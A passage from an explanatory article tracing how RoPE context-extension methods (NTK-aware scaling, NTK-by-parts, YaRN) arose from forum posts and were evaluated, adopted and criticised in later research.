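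Meta raised the base much further, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, for the programming models presented in *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, August 2023). It built them from Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, which had a trained length of 4,096 tokens, and fine-tuned them on texts of 16,384 tokens. The models' perplexity on long source files kept falling as the context grew to about 100,000 tokens, six times the length of the fine-tuning texts.

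Peng and colleagues count this as NTK-aware scaling. That is mathematically fair, since any higher base corresponds to some $s$ in bloc97's formula, here about 90. But Rozière and colleagues don't describe their method as derived from his. They contrast it with Meta's linear interpolation, say that it reduces a bias towards nearby tokens, and note in a footnote that bloc97 proposed raising the base "concurrently to our work". His post had been public for about two months when their paper came out. They may well have worked independently, as kaiokendev and Meta's earlier team apparently did, but the paper doesn't show when Meta started working on the base.

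The calculation for LLaMA also fits Code Llama. For a model trained on 4,096 tokens, a base of 1,000,000 puts the first new angle at about 112,000 tokens. When Peng and colleagues tested the 7B version on mathematical texts, its perplexity was 2.54 at 98,304 tokens and rose to 2.71 at 131,072. Rozière and colleagues found that the long context lowered scores on two sets of short programming problems, by an average of 0.52 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.9 on MBPP.

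A second team at Meta supplied the best evidence that bloc97 had been right about fine-tuning. For *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 2 7B on a further 80 billion tokens in texts of 32,768 tokens. Perplexity on books was 6.548 with unchanged RoPE, 6.341 with linear interpolation and 6.323 with a base of 500,000. The last two scores are very close, but only the model with the higher base maintained its performance up to 32,768 tokens when asked to repeat the first sentence of a text. A base of 500,000 is far higher than bloc97's formula gives for an eightfold extension, and it keeps every slow pair within its trained range up to about 68,000 tokens. Xiong and colleagues also wrote that r/LocalLLaMA users had suggested the idea concurrently.

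### How large the base should be

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) calls raising the base "the standard lever" for extending context. bloc97's own formula is also still in use. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists NTK-aware scaling for Hunyuan-A13B, which has a context of 256,000 tokens. *Lumina-Next* (2024) adapted the method to generate images larger than those in training.

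*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) proposes a rule to replace trial and error in choosing the base. It relates the context length that a larger base can support to the number of dimensions that complete a full turn in training, the same threshold that makes pair 41 decisive in LLaMA. Beyond that length, attention scores explode again. More surprisingly, smaller bases such as 500 also helped after fine-tuning. With a base of 500, even the slowest pair completes a full turn in about 2,850 tokens, so fine-tuning on texts of 4,096 tokens covers every angle of every pair.

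*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) looks at the content of the tokens instead. A query should on average give a higher score to a key that resembles it than to a random one, but rotation weakens this preference as distance grows. Each context length has a smallest base that preserves the preference at every distance within it. The bound is not strict, because a model with many layers can pass information along in steps, but it roughly matched the lengths that Llama 2 7B and two other models could actually use.

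*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026) gives a much weaker minimum, $b > L/2\pi$, which keeps the slowest pair from completing a turn within the context. LLaMA's original base of 10,000 meets this condition up to about 62,800 tokens, so the condition can't explain why LLaMA fails just beyond 2,048. Liu also derives a maximum, because if the base is too large, the slowest pairs turn so little per token that the computer's number format rounds the difference away.

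Training a model with a high base from the start doesn't make it work beyond its trained length. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), a model with a base of 500,000 scored 39.72 on retrieval and counting tasks at its trained length and close to 0 on longer texts. bloc97's change helps because it is made after training, so it can bring the angles of a long text back towards those the model was trained on.

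The best base also depends on the task. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) compared seven bases on artificial languages, including one whose strings must begin with a certain symbol and one whose strings must end with one. The usual base of 10,000 came last on both, but a base of $10^{12}$ did worse on a task that combined them. In real models, the slow pairs seem to matter most for finding information. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* examined four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the attention heads that copy facts from far back in a text depend on the slow pairs. These heads formed in all four models, although the models' bases differed by a factor of up to 100.

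In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) describe a trade-off that no choice of base removes entirely. Attention must keep scoring the right token higher as distance grows, while still distinguishing neighbouring positions. They derive a context length beyond which, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two scores can't meet both requirements. Across 49 long-context task settings, reasoning tasks mostly suffered when the wrong token came to score higher, and retrieval tasks when neighbouring positions became too hard to distinguish.

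## From forum posts to the YaRN paper

Peng and Quesnelle started working together because of a post on r/LocalLLaMA. Quesnelle described how it happened in a podcast interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025). He had been using language models to write choose-your-own-adventure stories, and the models kept running out of context. At first, the best one he could get had a context of 512 tokens. LLaMA's 2,048 impressed him, but then ChatGPT offered about 4,000, and he couldn't see how open models would reach that length. While experimenting with LLaMA's code, he halved the position numbers, so that they ran 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and the model could handle twice as much text. He posted the trick on the forum. Peng, who had been working on something similar but more advanced, messaged him and shared charts and data.

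Quesnelle also posted about it on Twitter, and someone well known in open-source AI invited him to a private group of about 30 researchers on the chat service Discord. That group grew into Nous Research, an organization that develops open AI models, with Quesnelle as a co-founder and Peng as chief scientist.

In the interview, Quesnelle describes the halving as his own discovery, but it is linear position interpolation with $s = 2$, a method he credited to kaiokendev in 2023. The YaRN paper cites kaiokendev's write-up, and Quesnelle, Shippole and kaiokendev are jointly credited with LLongMA, a model extended in the same way. Both accounts could be true, since halving the positions is easy to try and Quesnelle doesn't say when he did it. He may also have merged two events in memory. His forum post cited in the paper is about dynamic scaling, and it came after bloc97's post.

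### NTK-by-parts

bloc97 soon repaired the main flaw of NTK-aware scaling, which lets some of the slow pairs turn further than they did in training. He published the repair as a pull request (a proposed change to someone else's code) in scaled-rope, Quesnelle's code repository. It was public by 18 July 2023, when cebtenzzre (2023), in *llama*, proposed adding it to llama.cpp.

The new method, NTK-by-parts, treats each pair according to how many turns it makes in a text of the trained length:

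$$r_j = \frac{L}{\lambda_j}.$$

A pair that makes more than $\beta$ turns keeps its original speed. One that makes fewer than $\alpha$ turns slows by $s$, exactly as in linear interpolation. For the pairs in between, the method mixes the two speeds:

$$\theta_j' = (1-\gamma_j)\,\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma_j\,\theta_j, \qquad \gamma_j = \frac{r_j - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha}.$$

The weight $\gamma_j$ is 0 below $\alpha$ and 1 above $\beta$. Peng and colleagues found by experiment that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 32$ work well for LLaMA models, and they advise tuning both for other families.

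In LLaMA 7B, these settings leave pairs 0 to 16 alone, blend pairs 17 to 40, and slow pairs 41 to 63 by the full factor. For $s = 4$ the formulas give:

| Pair $j$ | Turns in training (2,048 tokens) | Slowed by, NTK-aware | Slowed by, NTK-by-parts | Turns at 8,192 tokens, NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | 1 | 1 | 1,304 |
| 16 | 33 | 1.4 | 1 | 130 |
| 20 | 18 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 49 |
| 24 | 10 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 20 |
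| 32 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 41 | 0.89 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 63 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 |

Pair 41, the first to leave its trained range under NTK-aware scaling, now stays within that range for all 8,192 tokens. A setting of 4 therefore gives four times the context, so users no longer have to find a higher value by trial and error.

The number of turns falls exponentially from one pair to the next, so of the 24 blended pairs, only pairs 17 to 20 end up closer to their original speed than to the fully slowed one. The reason for slowing the blended pairs at all is less obvious, because each made at least one full turn in training and so covered every angle. But pair 40 barely completed its one turn, so it met each angle at roughly one distance only, and a sharp cut-off between pairs 40 and 41 would treat two nearly identical pairs very differently. Peng and colleagues say only that such pairs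 "can have a bit of both". They chose a linear ramp because it was simple to program, and mention an alternative that would also work.

### Sharpening attention

YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", adds a second change to NTK-by-parts. The softmax has to divide its weight among all the tokens in the context, so in a longer text the relevant tokens tend to get a smaller share. YaRN counteracts this by making all the scores larger before the softmax. It divides them by $t\sqrt{d}$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, with

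$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{t}} = 0.1 \ln s + 1.$$

At $s = 16$ this is 1.277. YaRN multiplies both the query and the key by that number, which multiplies the score by its square, 1.63. If one token's scaled score is 2 higher than another's, it gets 7.4 times the other's weight without the correction and about 26 times with it.

The correction adds no computing time. Programs already store a table of RoPE's cosines and sines, and multiplying the whole table by 1.277 lengthens every query and key by the right amount without changing the attention code.

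Peng and colleagues found the formula by experiment. They applied NTK-by-parts to the four sizes of LLaMA without fine-tuning, looked for the value that gave the lowest perplexity at various scale factors, and fitted a curve to the results. The same curve suited Llama 2 fairly well. To see whether one value could serve for all texts, they measured perplexity in each 2,048-token stretch of 896 documents, each 16,000 tokens long. The best value was mostly the same across documents and positions, but it can differ between models. For a version of Mistral 7B, EleutherAI reports a coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.1.

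kaiokendev had tried a related idea before he turned to interpolation, when he multiplied the scores by the logarithm of the text's length. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) works out that YaRN's multiplier eventually grows with the square of that logarithm, because it applies to the query and the key alike. This describes extremely long texts. The term $0.1 \ln s$ doesn't even reach 1 until the text is about 22,000 times the trained length, and at $s = 32$ the scores grow by a factor of only 1.8.

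How much the correction helps depends on whether the model has had any fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B by a factor of 16 and measured its perplexity on the same ten mathematical documents they had used for the older methods:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-by-parts | 0 | 6.04 | 7.54 | >10 | >10 | >10 |
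| YaRN | 0 | 4.61 | 4.24 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 3.45 |
| NTK-by-parts | 400 | 4.14 | 3.75 | 3.62 | 3.12 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 400 | 4.19 | 3.77 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

Without fine-tuning, the model is usable only with the correction. YaRN's 3.45 at 32,768 tokens is slightly better than the 3.57 that linear interpolation reached after 400 steps. NTK-by-parts alone did worse here than NTK-aware scaling, which scored 5.22 at 8,192 tokens, although Peng and colleagues write that NTK-by-parts beats the older methods with and without fine-tuning.

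After 400 steps of fine-tuning, YaRN had lost most of its advantage over NTK-by-parts, which was marginally ahead at the two shortest lengths. On the MMLU exam questions, the fine-tuned NTK-by-parts model scored 32.7 and the YaRN model 30.0, against 35.7 for the original LLaMA 7B. YaRN was ahead on two of the other three short-text tests, by less than two points each. These results give someone who plans to fine-tune only a weak reason to prefer YaRN to NTK-by-parts, bloc97's method from July.

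### Llama 2 at 128,000 tokens

For their main demonstration, Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2, which was trained with a context length of 4,096 tokens. They fine-tuned the 7B and 13B models with $s = 16$ for 400 steps, on books cut into pieces of about 64,000 tokens. They then raised $s$ to 32 and trained for another 200 steps, keeping the pieces the same length because they lacked the computing power for longer ones. For the 7B model, the 600 steps took 384 hours of A100 time, compared with the 640 hours they list for Meta's linear interpolation to 16,384 tokens and the 6,400 for Code Llama.

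The 7B model's perplexity fell steadily from 3.56 at 8,192 tokens to 2.37 at 131,072, twice the length of any text in its fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues call this the ability to "train short, and test long". The scale factor of $s = 32$ explains much of this. It makes a distance of 131,072 tokens turn the slow pairs no further than a distance of 4,096 did in Llama 2's original training, so the angles of those pairs stay within the range the model was trained on. The version with $s = 16$ was fine-tuned on texts of the same length, but its perplexity at 131,072 tokens was above 10.

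Peng and colleagues ran the passkey test ten times at each length, with the number at a random place in the text. The 7B model with $s = 32$ found the number in 99.4% of trials on average, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Code Llama 13B did equally well, even though its perplexity had begun to rise by that length. The researchers took this as a sign that perplexity may be a poor guide to whether a model can attend to its whole context.

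The extension made the models somewhat worse on short texts. MMLU fell from 43.8 to 42.5 at $s = 16$ and 41.7 at $s = 32$ for the 7B model, and from 55.8 to 51.9 at $s = 32$ for the 13B model. Other scores hardly changed, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, went up slightly. So the paper's conclusion that YaRN can replace linear interpolation "with no downsides" is too strong, though the losses are small for a 32-fold extension.

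Linear interpolation also performed better at moderate lengths than that conclusion suggests. The company Together had used it to extend Llama 2 7B to 32,768 tokens. At that length, its model had a perplexity of 2.64, compared with 2.65 and 2.70 for the two YaRN models. It scored higher than both on MMLU (43.3) but clearly lower on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (47.6 against 52.3 and 52.1). Its perplexity rose above 100 at 65,536 tokens, where the YaRN models still worked.

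The most direct test of training efficiency only doubled the context length, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. After 400 steps, YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 at full length. LLongMA-2, the linear interpolation model by Quesnelle, Shippole and kaiokendev, had reached 3.34 after 1,000 steps. YaRN therefore saved training time without improving the result. According to the abstract, YaRN needs 2.5 times fewer steps and ten times fewer tokens than previous methods. This test matches the figure for steps, but YaRN used only 2.5 times fewer tokens in it.

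### Usernames among the authors

The preprint came out on 31 August 2023. Peng and colleagues gave their online names beside their real ones: "/u/bloc97" for Peng, "/u/emozilla" for Quesnelle, and Shippole's names on X and GitHub. Peng and Quesnelle listed Nous Research as their affiliation, Fan listed EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and Shippole listed none.

The references include bloc97's Reddit post and pull request, emozilla's Reddit post and kaiokendev's write-up, all under usernames. Peng and Quesnelle thus cited their own work by username, as they did for kaiokendev, who was not an author of the paper. They said they wrote the paper partly to give a complete account of previously unpublished methods.

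ICLR accepted the paper for 2024, and Peng and colleagues' poster there still cites bloc97 and kaiokendev by username. In a later version of the paper, Peng and colleagues removed the Reddit names from the author list, although the contact addresses still begin with "bloc" and "emozilla". That version also misprints the formula for linear interpolation, multiplying positions by $s$ where the preprint correctly divides them.

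An, Huang and colleagues (2024) also cited forum posts in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, a paper from another leading conference, ICML. They listed "LocalLLaMA" as the author of both bloc97's and emozilla's posts, so someone reading only the reference list would not learn that two people wrote them, or that the same two co-wrote the YaRN paper cited further down.

### YaRN in later models

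llama.cpp had working code for NTK-by-parts before the paper existed, and cebtenzzre turned it into an implementation of YaRN once the paper appeared. bloc97 joined the discussion on 6 September to thank him and to point out an error. The code assumed a trained length of 2,048 tokens, which was wrong for Llama 2. He explained that a program has to store two lengths for every YaRN model, the original and the extended one, because the formulas for sorting the pairs need the original. The developers merged the code on 1 November 2023, with Quesnelle credited as a co-author.

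DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also depends on YaRN. *Limitations of the current YaRN RoPE implementation and how to fix them*, a discussion among llama.cpp users, begins with the shortcut of multiplying the cosines and sines and covers the problems that llama.cpp's YaRN code caused for supporting the model. The evidence is thinner for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. *YARN vs RoPE*, a teaching page at Oakland University in Michigan, lists them among models that use YaRN. The page gets the attention correction right, but its rule for sorting the pairs leaves out the trained length, so it is not a reliable guide to the details.

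Researchers now use YaRN as a standard baseline for new methods. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, which introduced an alternative called RoPE-ID in March 2026, tested it against four other methods. YaRN without fine-tuning was the strongest of the four. RoPE-ID did better than YaRN in a 1-billion-parameter model and worse in a 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison stopped at four times the trained length because methods that need no fine-tuning generally get worse beyond that. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model for 128,000 tokens, combining RoPE-ID with YaRN-style scaling beat either method alone at every length.

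Developers often use such methods without further training. *Jet-Long* calls this the dominant way to run open-weight models on long inputs, such as large codebases or the records of an AI agent's work.

Fine-tuning with YaRN doesn't guarantee good results on texts longer than those used in the fine-tuning. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) compares ordinary YaRN with a randomized variant. In one set of tests, a model trained with ordinary YaRN scored 89.1 at its fine-tuning length but averaged 59.3 across four longer lengths. The randomized variant scored 96.0 at the fine-tuning length and averaged 72.7 across the longer ones.

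### Is light fine-tuning enough?

A more basic objection is that changing the angles and fine-tuning briefly doesn't teach a model to use a long text. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), Gao, Wettig and colleagues wrote that methods with minimal training, including linear interpolation and YaRN, fail even a simple needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find one statement hidden in a long text. They argued that a model needs billions of tokens of long documents to learn this reliably.

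That doesn't necessarily contradict YaRN's 99.4% in the passkey test, because a five-digit number stands out in repetitive filler, and finding a sentence among ordinary prose is probably harder. The difference in training is also smaller than it sounds, because the 600 steps for Llama 2 came to about 2.5 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for their own model, ProLong, which can read up to 512,000 tokens. They too raised RoPE's base as the texts got longer, so they disagree with the YaRN paper mainly about training.

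Gao and colleagues varied the share of long documents while training Llama 3 8B. As the share rose, perplexity on books kept improving, but the average score on practical tasks, such as summarizing legal documents and answering questions about a book, peaked when long documents made up 60% of the training data. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned only on long texts and relied heavily on perplexity to judge the result. Mixing in good short texts might have given them a more useful model, and perhaps a smaller drop on MMLU, without any change to YaRN itself.

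A perfect needle-in-a-haystack score is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder tasks. Gao and colleagues reproduced an earlier training recipe that scored 100 on that test. The resulting model scored only 23.1 at ranking documents by relevance, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.0.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI argue against rescaling RoPE at all. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, they propose DroPE, which removes RoPE from a finished model and then trains the model briefly to work without it. The model can still infer something about word order because each token can attend only to the tokens before it. They argue that position information is very helpful while a model is learning, since models trained without it from the start struggle to develop useful attention patterns, but that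 relying on it later prevents the model from handling longer texts.

In a blog post of the same title, Sakana AI argues that methods like YaRN change which distant tokens a query picks out. To keep a long text within the trained range, these methods have to slow the slow pairs further, and models use those pairs to match tokens by meaning. In retrieval tests, Gelberg and colleagues found that YaRN without fine-tuning on long texts did about as well as cutting the text to the trained length. This would explain how a model can have low perplexity on a long text and still miss a fact far back in it.

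This criticism applies most directly to YaRN without fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues reached 128,000 tokens only with fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models did retrieve the passkey from far beyond the original 4,096 tokens. DroPE also needs extra training, which Sakana AI puts at less than 1% of the original amount, while Peng and colleagues put YaRN's at less than about 0.1%. DroPE's practical advantage is that all of its extra training can use short texts, which need much less memory.
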